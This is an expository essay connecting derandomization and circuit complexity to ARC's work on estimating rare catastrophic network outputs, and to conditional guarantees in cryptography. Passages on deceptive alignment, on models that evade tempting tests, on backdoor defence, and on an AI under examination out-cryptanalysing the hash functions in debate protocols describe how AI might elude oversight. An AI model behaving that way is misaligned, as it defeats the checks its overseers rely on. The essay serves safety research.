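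The algorithms behind the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis achieve such a saving for small circuits. They count the solutions of a k-SAT formula exactly. A circuit with s gates can be written as a 3-SAT formula with one variable for each input and gate and a few conditions for each gate. For such formulas, Anthropic's version takes time 2^O(s/√log s), which is less than 2ⁿ as long as s is below a small multiple of n√(log n). This limit on s is the source of the n√(log n) in the recent lower bound for Eᴺᴾ.

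*Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* extends the method to circuits whose AND and OR gates may have any number of inputs, but its lower bound is smaller by a factor of log log n. The counting algorithms solve circuit acceptance estimation deterministically and without error, but they are faster than exhaustive search only for circuits with few gates per input bit. Williams's theorem requires an algorithm that is faster than exhaustive search for circuits of every polynomial size.

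### Derandomizing most inputs, or one input at a time

Derandomization requires weaker assumptions if the deterministic algorithm may fail on a few inputs. Impagliazzo and Wigderson proved that if BPP ≠ EXP, meaning that randomized polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve every problem in EXP, then every BPP problem has a deterministic subexponential-time algorithm that, for infinitely many input lengths, is correct on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. The converse also holds.

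Chen, Rothblum and Tell (2022), in *Unstructured Hardness to Average-Case Randomness*, base their result for RP on the assumption that counting groups of k mutual friends in a network of n people is hard. Specifically, for every c there must be some k for which this takes randomized algorithms more than nᶜ steps. It follows that every problem in RP has a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm that, at every input length, fails on at most a fraction 1/nᵃ of inputs, for any chosen a. Their result for BPP needs a different assumption and about log n bits of advice. In circuit acceptance estimation each input is a whole circuit, so an average-case method could be completely wrong about a particular trained network.

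In 2021, Lijie Chen and Roei Tell instead proposed building a separate list of random-looking strings for each input x. They start from a function f with many output bits and build the list from the steps of computing f(x). If the list misleads a randomized algorithm on x, that failure yields a much faster way to compute f(x). The derandomization therefore works on every input x for which no such faster way exists.

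For derandomization to work on all but finitely many inputs, f must be so hard that any randomized algorithm within a fixed polynomial time limit computes it correctly on only finitely many inputs. No yes-or-no question is this hard, because always answering "yes" or always answering "no" is right infinitely often. van Melkebeek and Mocelin Sdroievski call the result a near-equivalence. Functions this hard exist if promise-BPP is contained in P, but the converse also requires that f have circuits whose depth is much smaller than their size. They proved a similar result, without the depth restriction, for interactive proofs in which the verifier flips coins.

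Lu and colleagues applied Chen and Tell's method to a search problem. The input is a circuit that turns coin flips into 1,000-bit strings, and the task is to find a string that the circuit produces with probability below 1%. At most 100 strings can have probability 1% or more, so any 101 different strings include a correct answer, and a random string is almost certainly correct. Yet a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm that always finds a correct answer would prove P = BPP, provided that it can also run as a sufficiently shallow circuit.

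## Estimating a network's behaviour without sampling it

Like the researchers who want to prove P = BPP, ARC is looking for a replacement for random samples, but its reason is different. Sampling cannot measure how often a network does something very rare, and a rare output could be catastrophic.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a simple training scheme. A developer builds a detector that labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. One process searches for kinds of input that make catastrophes more likely, while another adjusts the model to make catastrophes less likely. Both processes require an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, and the obvious way to get one is to run the model on random inputs.

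Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. A catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so seeing one takes about 10¹⁸ random inputs, or over 30,000 years at a million runs per second. Someone who knows about the three conditions can instead estimate each one's probability from about a million runs and multiply the results, which takes about 3 million runs in total. This estimate is rough, because each condition will occur only about once. Seeing each condition 100 times would take 100 times as many runs, as would seeing 100 catastrophes directly.

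Multiplying the three estimates is safe only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the probability of a catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the product, but the three separate estimates would be the same. Evidence for independence therefore has to come from the structure of the model and the detector.

Some catastrophes would not show up in any realistic number of samples. ARC's example is a model that misbehaves when given the factors of RSA-2048, a published product of two secret primes. Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) add in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that a highly intelligent system may not fall for tests designed to tempt it.

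### Deducing an average from structure

A heuristic estimator estimates an average from a description of the computation, and assumes that quantities are independent unless given a reason not to. Consider the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) with random input bits. The simplest estimator, mean propagation, passes only the probability of a 1 from gate to gate. Each inner AND gives 1 with probability 1/4, so mean propagation estimates 1/16 for the whole circuit. The correct answer is 1/8, because the output is 1 exactly when all three bits are. The estimate is wrong because x₂ feeds both inner gates, and a better estimator could correct it if given an explanation that points this out.

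ARC now calls such estimators "mechanistic". It has no formal definition of the word, but the central rule is never to assume that unexamined inputs behave like the examined ones. For example, suppose mean propagation gives an average output of 0 for a network with n-bit inputs, but the network outputs 1 on all of 100 test inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator must give 100/2ⁿ, because it has found no structure that connects those 100 inputs to the rest. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, in line with its no-coincidence principle, and the estimator needs that explanation before it can give an estimate of 1.

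Mechanistic estimators may still use randomness. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives the example of scoring each number up to 2³⁰ as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and estimating the average score. Both methods can start by picking 1,000 numbers at random and adding up their scores. A sampler then divides the total by 1,000, while a mechanistic estimator divides it by 2³⁰, which amounts to guessing a score of zero for every number it has not checked.

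The rule also covers a network's components. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator must not assume they are correlated in general. ARC is worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. Such a model's good behaviour on tested inputs is weak evidence of how it will behave on others.

### The matching sampling principle

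ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimators can always do at least as well as sampling. Let M be an architecture, such as a type of neural network, with parameters θ. It takes a context c and an input x, both strings of bits, and outputs a number. The matching sampling principle (MSP) states that for every M there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

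1. G(θ, π, c, ε) runs in time at most proportional to 1/ε² runs of M.
2. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no larger than that of sampling with 1/ε² inputs:
average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − average over x of M(θ, c, x))² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance of M(θ, c, x) over x.
3. G is mechanistic.

The contexts keep π from simply containing the answer. With 100-bit contexts, there are 2¹⁰⁰ averages, far too many for π to list.

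An example shows why the principle might be true. A circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although mean propagation gives 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. Perhaps the circuit depends on only ten of its bits, and by chance outputs 1 for slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 settings. Then π can identify the ten bits, and G can try all 1,024 settings and get the exact answer. If G has time for only 512 settings, it can count each of the others as one half. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. ARC expects many cases like this one, where the best mechanistic estimate is only slightly better than sampling, so the general principle requires only that the mechanistic estimate be as accurate as sampling.

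The MSP does not require that anyone can find π. ARC therefore has a second version, called "train and explain". In this version, every training algorithm T that turns a string s of random bits into parameters θ must have an explaining algorithm E that turns the same s into π, in time at most proportional to T's. The other conditions stay the same, except that the error bound also averages over s. E would build up the explanation during training. If this took as long as the training, it would double the total computation, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

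### What a proof would imply

Suppose G had to be accurate for every context and received no explanation. Let θ be empty, let c describe a circuit, and let M run that circuit on x. The variance of an output that is always 0 or 1 is at most 1/4, so with ε = 0.1 the estimate would be within 0.05 of every circuit's true acceptance probability. If G were also deterministic, it would solve circuit acceptance estimation in polynomial time. This would prove that P = BPP and that NEXP is not contained in P/poly. If G could use randomness, neither result would follow, since sampling is already this accurate.

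ARC does not conjecture anything this strong. Because π cannot depend on c, G would have to handle the worst possible program without any help, which ARC says is too much to expect.

Because the guarantee averages over contexts, it can allow a large error on any one of them. If c has 20 bits, there are 1,048,576 contexts, and an error on one of them adds less than a millionth of its square to the average. To guarantee an error below 0.05 on a particular context, G would need about a million times as many runs as before, and each extra bit of context doubles this number. A context that describes a circuit has more bits than the circuit's input (unless the circuit ignores some input bits), so trying every input would be faster. Using the averaged guarantee this way therefore does not give the small saving over exhaustive search that Williams's theorem requires.

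### Stored samples satisfy the formal conditions

The first two conditions of the MSP are easy to meet. The following argument, which is not in ARC's post, uses π to store a good set of samples. Let n be the number of bits in x.

1. Treat each n-bit string as an element of a finite field with 2ⁿ elements. Two random elements a and b define a list of inputs b + a·i, with a different field element i for each entry. Any two entries are independent of each other, although larger groups are not. The seed (a, b) takes 2n bits.
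2. Run M on N inputs from the list and average the outputs. The expected squared error is the variance divided by N, exactly as for fully independent samples, because the variance of a sum depends only on pairs of its terms.
3. This holds for every context, so it also holds on average over contexts. At least one seed must do no worse than the average seed. Store that seed in π. G can now run M on a fixed list, without flipping coins, and meet the error bound for ε² = 1/N.
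4. The same π has to work for every tolerance, and a seed that is good for 100 samples may be bad for 10,000. So store a separate seed for each N = 1, 2, 4, and so on up to 2ⁿ⁻¹. Rounding 1/ε² up to a power of two at most doubles the running time. If G needs more than 2ⁿ⁻¹ samples, it can run M on all 2ⁿ inputs and get the exact answer.

This makes n seeds of 2n bits each, or 2n² bits in total. With a suitable order for the i's, G can produce each new input in about n steps, no longer than M takes to read it.

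For a network with 1,000 input bits, the seeds take up 2 million bits. A single fully connected layer with 1,000 neurons has a million weights, or 16 million bits at 16 bits per weight, so π is short enough. In general, the argument requires θ to have at least about n² bits. If θ is shorter, a single seed can be used for all tolerances, but G may then need n times as many runs. The argument also assumes that ε is at most 1, because for larger ε the first condition does not guarantee G enough time to run M even once.

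The "train and explain" version is no harder. If we also average over the training randomness s, we find that for each training algorithm, some fixed set of seeds works. E can have these seeds built in and output them without using any information from the training process.

When θ is long enough, the first two conditions can be proved outright, so they cannot imply an open statement such as P = BPP unless that statement is also provable by known means. Whether the full MSP implies such a statement depends on the definition of "mechanistic".

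ARC would reject the stored samples, because G's estimate relies on the other inputs resembling the ones on the list. A formal definition would have to exclude them too, which may be difficult because ARC does not require G to be able to verify π. For example, π may include the claim that θ defines a random-looking function whose average happens to be unusually high. A claim that the stored inputs are representative is also unverifiable. ARC allows π to include an oddity that results from how θ was selected, but not one that arose by accident. No one has yet formalized this distinction.

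Stored samples satisfy the formal part of the MSP without revealing anything about how the network works. This limits the claim, in FAR.AI's summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, that the MSP could serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally.

### A failed attempt to replace the word "mechanistic"

ARC spent about six months on a stronger conjecture that might have removed the need to define "mechanistic". The squared error of sampling after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so its sum over all N, the "cumulative squared error", is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite cumulative squared error, and so beats sampling by roughly a logarithmic factor. If that were true, researchers could have searched for any estimator with this property and hoped that it would be mechanistic. Since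 the property is purely formal, AI systems could have done much of the searching.

*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) reports a counterexample to the conjecture, found by an internal OpenAI model. ARC confirmed it in Lean. The counterexample applies when M is a black box and only the number of queries counts. Refuting the conjecture for actual computations may require assuming that some problem is computationally hard, so even refuting a proposed guarantee can depend on an open question.

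Even without the counterexample, the property would have been an imperfect substitute, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample points more evenly than chance would, often beat sampling in the same way but are not mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues see the counterexample as evidence against finding any simple formal substitute, but only a small reason to doubt the MSP itself. They called the project, which took about a person-year, a strategic mistake because they could have predicted that AI would soon have a good chance of solving such a problem.

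### When guessing zero is good enough

The MSP's error bound is easy to meet when an event is rare. The LessWrong post *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* illustrates this with a lock that opens for only one combination. Guessing that the lock never opens takes no work, but its squared error is tiny.

In the example of the three conditions, the variance is about 10⁻¹⁸, so the bound allows a squared error of ε² × 10⁻¹⁸. An estimator that always outputs zero has a squared error of 10⁻³⁶, so it meets the bound until 1/ε² exceeds 10¹⁸, which is also when sampling begins to find catastrophes. An estimator could satisfy the MSP at every computationally feasible tolerance and still fail to detect that a catastrophe is possible.

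ARC replies that the MSP is a minimum standard. It hopes that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling for every θ will greatly outperform sampling on trained networks, because they contain so much structure. The MSP does not imply this, so evidence for it has to come from actual estimators.

### Random half-spaces and random products

ARC began with problems in which everything is random, so there is no θ to explain and G receives no π. An estimator for such a problem could still have good sampling seeds built in for each problem size, which would again let it match sampling without any understanding. But these seeds would not make the estimator much faster than sampling.

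The first problem was to estimate the probability that a random direction x lies in all of k random half-spaces, where each half-space consists of the directions within 90 degrees of some vector v. This is also the probability that all k neurons in a one-layer ReLU network are active. ARC's algorithm starts with the constant 1. For each half-space, it multiplies by a function that is 1 inside the half-space and 0 outside, then replaces the result with the best approximation by a polynomial of degree d. It picks the largest d for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε², where n is now the number of dimensions. For n = 100 and the accuracy of 10,000 samples, this gives d = 2.

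With only two half-spaces, even d = 1 is very accurate. In 100 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.1. If it is 0.1, the true probability is 1/4 + arcsin(0.1)/2π, or 0.26594. The best linear approximation to the first half-space, for normally distributed x, is 1/2 + 0.399(v·x). Multiplying this by the second half-space and averaging gives 1/4 + 0.1/2π, or 0.26592. Sampling would need over 200 million runs to get this close.

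The difficult part was making the algorithm fast enough. Fitting the polynomials by ordinary regression takes time proportional to 1/ε⁴. ARC reduced this to about k(log 1/ε)²/ε² by writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with each other when the inputs are normally distributed.

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) extends the method to other products of random functions. One example is the number of solutions to a random 3-SAT formula, where each factor is 1 if a particular condition holds and 0 otherwise. The algorithm multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step, because its description would otherwise grow exponentially. It can use the distribution of the remaining factors, whose exact effect is not known in advance, to keep the parts of the result that will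 matter most on average.

These algorithms match or beat sampling up to logarithmic factors, except on the permanent of a random matrix of 0s and 1s, where ARC's algorithm is worse than sampling by more than that. The problem is trivial if the entries are −1 and 1 instead. The permanent of a 10 × 10 matrix is then a sum of 3,628,800 terms, each −1 or 1, and any two terms are uncorrelated. The average of the terms is therefore typically about 0.0005 away from zero, which makes guessing zero as accurate as sampling 3.6 million terms.

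### Cumulant propagation in wide random networks

ARC's strongest result concerns random neural networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. Each network has L hidden layers of n neurons, and its weights are independent normal random numbers with variance 2/n. The paper's algorithm receives the weights of one such network and estimates the network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

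The method, cumulant propagation, dates from 2022. Cumulants are numbers that describe a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far the distribution is from normal. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates those of each layer in turn, through to the output, without ever running the network on an input. It keeps cumulants only up to some order K.

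Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants in a simple, exact way. ReLU is harder because it is not linear. For two normally distributed neurons with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance r, the covariance after ReLU is a series that begins

r/4 + r²/4π + …

In a wide network, r is typically around 1/√n. For r = 0.1, these two terms add up to 0.02580, which is correct to five decimal places. But for a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself, r = 1, and the two terms give 0.330 instead of 0.341. This error does not shrink as the network gets wider.

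Wu and colleagues therefore separately treat cumulants that include the same neuron more than once. With K = 2, for example, they calculate the variances of normally distributed neurons exactly and use the series only for pairs of different neurons. For odd K, they also track one extra number that summarizes the cumulants of the next order. In their experiments, the error stopped shrinking with width without these two adjustments.

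They prove two theorems for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions. For a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of order ε². The basic algorithm takes no longer, up to a constant factor. A second version stores the cumulants more compactly and takes time proportional to n/ε², provided that ε² is at most about 1/n². At width 256, this is 256 times faster than sampling, ignoring constant factors.

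Neither theorem relies on an unproven statement. The algorithm is deterministic, but it only has to be accurate on average over random weights, so it does not derandomize anything in the worst case. The factor-of-n gain is also a formal result, and it does not depend on how "mechanistic" is defined.

The experiments used ReLU, which is not a polynomial. To measure the errors, the researchers estimated each network's true average from about 17 billion samples.

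| Hidden layers (width 256) | Best cumulant algorithms compared with sampling at equal computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | Squared error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | Squared error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Worse than sampling at K = 4 |

Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling reduced the error by a factor of only 1 to 10. The researchers conjecture that the squared error of their algorithm grows at most like (L/n)ᴷ. If it grows at this rate, doubling the depth L makes the squared error 16 times larger at K = 4. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling when the depth keeps growing, or when the width is fixed and the required accuracy keeps increasing. The comparison counts arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithms are often slower than sampling because ARC has not optimized them for real hardware.

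For rare events, Wu and colleagues measured the error relative to the true probability, so that guessing zero would not look accurate. They replaced the last activation function in a network of width 256 with a test of whether the value exceeds 3. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the algorithm had a relative error below 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000. 5,695 samples would contain no such event 99% of the time. The algorithm beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

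These events occur in random networks, which contain nothing hidden by training. But the result shows that an estimator designed to match sampling on average can do far better than sampling in the tails, as ARC had hoped.

### What trained networks would need

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because all training starts from one. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimator after each training step. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder.

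Cumulant propagation works on random networks because their activations are close to normally distributed, so the low-order cumulants contain most of the information. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important. An explanation would have to identify the few that matter, because there are too many high-order cumulants to track. A layer of 256 neurons has over a trillion fifth-order cumulants, counting different orderings separately.

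ARC first attempted a problem of this kind with a network that has one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second layer of weights. Here π contains coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. In 2025 ARC believed it could learn these coefficients during training, but it still had to find an efficient way to sum an infinite series built from them. It could sum the series by brute force only when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

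A more general idea is to treat a trained network's weights as a typical random draw from a more structured distribution, and to use a description of that distribution as π. AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, has a very short description of this sort: the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed. But getting from this description to the weights takes an entire training run. ARC suggests that π might consist of a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. ARC also acknowledges that compressing the weights does not quite work as originally proposed. A network might begin by scrambling its weights with a function that is hard to invert, and π would then have to describe the scrambled result instead.

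The theorems assume normally distributed inputs, but no formula describes what people ask a chatbot, so ARC accepts that it has to learn the distribution of real inputs from samples. It would still analyse the model mechanistically. Its reason is that training may have optimized the model to look good to people, whereas nothing has optimized the world's data to deceive them.

In June 2026, ARC launched a contest to get outside help with the base case. Contestants estimate the average output of random networks with width 256 and eight hidden layers, the depth at which ARC's own algorithm started to do worse than sampling. At least $100,000 in prizes is planned, and contestants may use any method, including sampling. Hilton and colleagues strongly expect the best method to be mechanistic. They also say that good mechanistic estimators are difficult to design for trained networks, even tiny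 ones.

The MSP makes some surprising predictions. For example, Wu and colleagues point out that we should be able to estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules and each program's strengths and weaknesses. No one has demonstrated anything close to this. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) directed readers to a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, about obstacles to finding explanations and to using them for anomaly detection and low probability estimation. A year later, ARC conceded in its own overview that its researchers did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure and use it in an estimate. ARC wrote that good toy examples would be a major success and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

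## Guarantees that assume an open statement: the example of cryptography

Cryptographers have relied on conditional guarantees since the 1970s. For most of their schemes, a proof of security that didn't assume an open statement would also prove P ≠ NP.

### One-way functions and P versus NP

A function f is one-way if it can be computed in polynomial time, but every efficient algorithm that is given f(x) for a random x almost always fails to find an input that produces f(x). The standard candidate is multiplying two large primes. Pseudorandom functions, digital signatures and nearly all encryption with short keys can exist only if one-way functions do.

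A proof that a one-way function exists would also prove P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, every function that is easy to compute is also easy to invert. Suppose f is easy to compute and y = f(x) for some unknown x of 1,000 bits. Whether any 1,000-bit input that begins with 0 gives y is an NP question, because computing f on such an input quickly confirms a yes. If P = NP, an algorithm can answer this question quickly, which gives a correct first bit. It can then keep that bit fixed and find the second in the same way. After 1,000 questions it has a complete input that gives y, whereas trying every input could take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts.

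Nobody knows whether P ≠ NP implies that one-way functions exist. P ≠ NP is only a worst-case claim, while a one-way function requires a way to randomly generate hard instances together with their solutions.

A few schemes need no assumption. The one-time pad, for example, is secure against unlimited computing power, but its secret key must be as long as all the messages together. For everything else, cryptographers give a reduction, which is a proof that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a specific problem that researchers believe to be hard.

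### A reduction, step by step

In Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption scheme, the receiver publishes a number N, the product of two secret primes. The sender encrypts a message m as the remainder of m² divided by N. Rabin proved that anyone who can recover the messages can factor N. For example, let N = 77, and suppose a program finds square roots modulo 77.

1. Pick a random number, say 10. Its square, 100, leaves the remainder 23.
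2. Give 23 to the program. Modulo 77, 23 has four square roots: 10, 67, 32 and 45. The program has no way of knowing which of them we started from.
3. If it returns 45, subtract 10 to get 35. The greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7, a factor of N. If it returns 32, the same calculation gives 11.
4. If it returns 10 or 67, we learn nothing and start again with a new number.

Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, so the chance that 20 attempts all fail is less than one in a million. Breaking the scheme therefore takes at least about half as much work as factoring N.

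This guarantee covers only attackers who see encrypted messages. An attacker who can persuade the receiver to decrypt numbers the attacker chooses can factor N by following the same four steps, with the receiver in place of the program.

### Loose reductions and their critics

Rabin's reduction is tight, losing only a factor of about two, but many others lose far more. In a signature scheme called full domain hash, the signer compresses a message with a hash function and applies a secret RSA operation to the result. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway's 1996 security proof turns a forger into a program that solves the RSA problem, but the program must guess in advance which of the hashed messages the forger will forge a signature for. If the forger can compute 2⁶⁰ hashes, the guess is right with probability 2⁻⁶⁰. So if solving the RSA problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps, the proof guarantees only that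 forgery takes about 2⁶⁸ steps.

In 2000 Jean-Sébastien Coron improved the proof so that the loss depends on the number of signatures the forger has seen. With 2³⁰ signatures, the guarantee rises to about 2⁹⁸ steps. A developer who wants a guarantee of 2¹²⁸ needs an RSA problem 2³⁰ times as hard, which means longer keys and slower signatures. No known attack exploits the gap, so the shorter keys may be just as secure, but the proof does not show it.

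In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004), the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that the phrase "provable security" overstates what the proofs establish. They complained that people cite loose proofs and then choose key sizes as if the proofs were tight, that definitions of security can omit attacks that matter, and that errors in proofs can go unnoticed for years. One of their examples was OAEP, a method of preparing messages for RSA encryption that Bellare and Rogaway published in 1994. Victor Shoup found a gap in its security proof in 2001, and other researchers soon repaired the proof for RSA, but with a looser reduction.

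Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that the criticism rested on misconceptions and that cryptography needed rigorous analysis. Ivan Damgård also defended proofs in 2007, but he agreed that people often misunderstand what theoretical results mean for practice. Both sides accepted that the proofs are conditional but disagreed about how much a conditional proof adds to the evidence from failed attacks. One clear benefit of such proofs is that cryptanalysts can concentrate on a handful of problems instead of thousands of schemes.

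### What makes an assumption trustworthy

In 2003 Moni Naor proposed classifying assumptions by how easily someone could show that they are false. The assumption that factoring is hard does well on this test, because one can publish a large number and, if anyone announces its factors, everyone else can check them with one multiplication.

A challenge like this is informative only if capable people have tried it. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) describe this as normal practice in cryptography, where "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

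With some assumptions about lattices, a designer also need not worry that typical keys happen to be easy to break. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the hard problem is to find a short step between two of its points when the grid has hundreds of dimensions. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that an algorithm for random instances of a certain lattice problem could be used to find fairly short steps in every lattice. Breaking a random key is then as hard as finding such steps in the hardest lattice. Oded Regev proved a similar theorem in 2005 for learning with errors (LWE), the problem behind much of today's lattice cryptography.

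These theorems don't reduce the assumption to P ≠ NP, because nobody has shown that finding "fairly short" steps is NP-hard to the accuracy the theorems require. Koblitz, Menezes and two colleagues have also pointed out that Regev's reduction is very loose.

### Assumptions that failed

SIKE was a key-exchange scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Each party takes a secret path from one elliptic curve to another and publishes the curve at the end. For the exchange to work, each must also publish where the path sends certain points. The scheme's security depended on the assumption that these extra points do not help an attacker find the path.

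Researchers had studied this idea since 2011, and in July 2022 the US standards institute NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition. Weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used the extra points and a theorem from 1997 to recover a key in about an hour on a single processor core. The more general problem of finding a path without the extra points remained hard, but confidence in that older problem had been a poor guide to the security of the special case that SIKE used.

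AI systems found several more weaknesses in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme in another NIST competition. Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026) reports that HAWK had survived two years of expert review before the model found a hidden symmetry in about 60 hours, working largely alone. This cut the work of recovering a key for the smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The attack took 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). Birch writes that the designers then withdrew HAWK from the competition.

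In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on problems related to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's new standards. Both use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes them more efficient. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, gives the running time as n^O(log n) when one measure of the lattice grows and another stays fixed. Researchers had expected quantum attacks to take much longer than this as n grows. A worst-case reduction doesn't protect against such an attack, because it shows only that random instances are as hard as the hardest ones, and the hardest structured instances may be easier than people thought.

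The actual standards are not in immediate danger. They use n = 256, for which n^(log₂ n) would be only 2⁶⁴, but with the factors this formula omits, an attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. Anthropic found no improved attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and CIRG considers its other results meaningful evidence for their security. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare.

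The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows an even larger gap between theory and practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so the algorithm makes no real instance easier, even though every lower bound that was proved by assuming the hypothesis is now unproven. An assumption about a specific key size and number of steps is therefore more useful to a developer than one about what happens as n grows.

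On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

A scheme can also fail when its assumption is true. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to find faults in eight published constructions. In one, a commitment could be opened to reveal any message. Every fault was in the construction or the argument for it, rather than in the assumption.

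### Checking an AI with cryptography

Debate researchers have taken cryptography as a model. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* expresses the hope that debate protocols will play a role in training AI similar to the one cryptographic protocols play in computer security, by providing provable guarantees under clear assumptions.

Two of the four single-prover protocols by Chen and colleagues rely on cryptography, so they are secure only against provers that run in polynomial time. In the spot-check protocol, for example, the prover uses a hash function to commit to its list of answers. A prover that could find two lists with the same hash could commit to one and later reveal entries from the other. The protocol therefore assumes that no efficient algorithm finds such a pair, and proving this assumption would again imply P ≠ NP.

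A long record of failed attacks is weaker evidence that a hash function is secure here than in ordinary cryptography, because the possible attacker is the AI under examination, which may be a better cryptanalyst than the people who chose the function. A longer hash makes brute force harder, since finding a collision takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts for 256 bits and 2²⁵⁶ for 512 bits. The extra length may not help if the AI finds a structural weakness like the one in HAWK.

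### Backdoors: an impossibility result that needs cryptography

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses cryptography to show that a kind of defence is impossible. In the paper's game, an attacker chooses a function and is then given a random input as the trigger. The attacker alters the function so that its output changes on the trigger but almost nowhere else. A defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

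The positive result needs no cryptographic assumption. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defender can win the game for that class. The defender learns a fresh copy of the function from random examples, which almost never include the trigger, and checks whether the copy agrees with the given function on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this and takes a majority vote to make errors rare.

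The negative result covers all polynomial-size circuits and assumes that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. The attacker takes a pseudorandom function, changes its value at the trigger and obfuscates the result. An efficient defender does hardly better than guessing. Obfuscation is harder to test directly than factoring, because a challenger would have to confirm that two circuits agree on every input. But Christiano and colleagues note that Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to construct it from well-studied hardness assumptions.

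Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If P = NP, an algorithm can quickly find a small circuit that fits any set of examples, so small circuits are learnable. The positive result then implies that an efficient defender could win. An unconditional proof of the negative result would therefore prove P ≠ NP.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their exact construction, but they find it much more plausible that a trained model is obfuscated in some informal sense.

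### Stability: an assumption about arguments

In prover-estimator debate, B assigns probabilities to A's sub-claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest A can win if it knows the answers to its sub-claims and its argument is stable, a condition that has nothing to do with complexity classes. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim is judged wrongly with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

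The definition allows for coordinated errors. Suppose two thirds of 900 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion follows the majority. If each study has an independent 1% chance of being misjudged, the conclusion almost never changes. Now suppose that 4% of the time, a random quarter of the 600 favourable studies are misjudged together. Each study is still misjudged at most 1% of the time, but the favourable studies lose their majority 4% of the time, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs every one of its q sub-claims has ρ = q, the worst possible value.

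The mistaken first version of the theorem used conditional probabilities, while the corrected definition uses the separate probability of each sub-claim. As in Naskrecki's examples, the error was in how the proof used the assumption.

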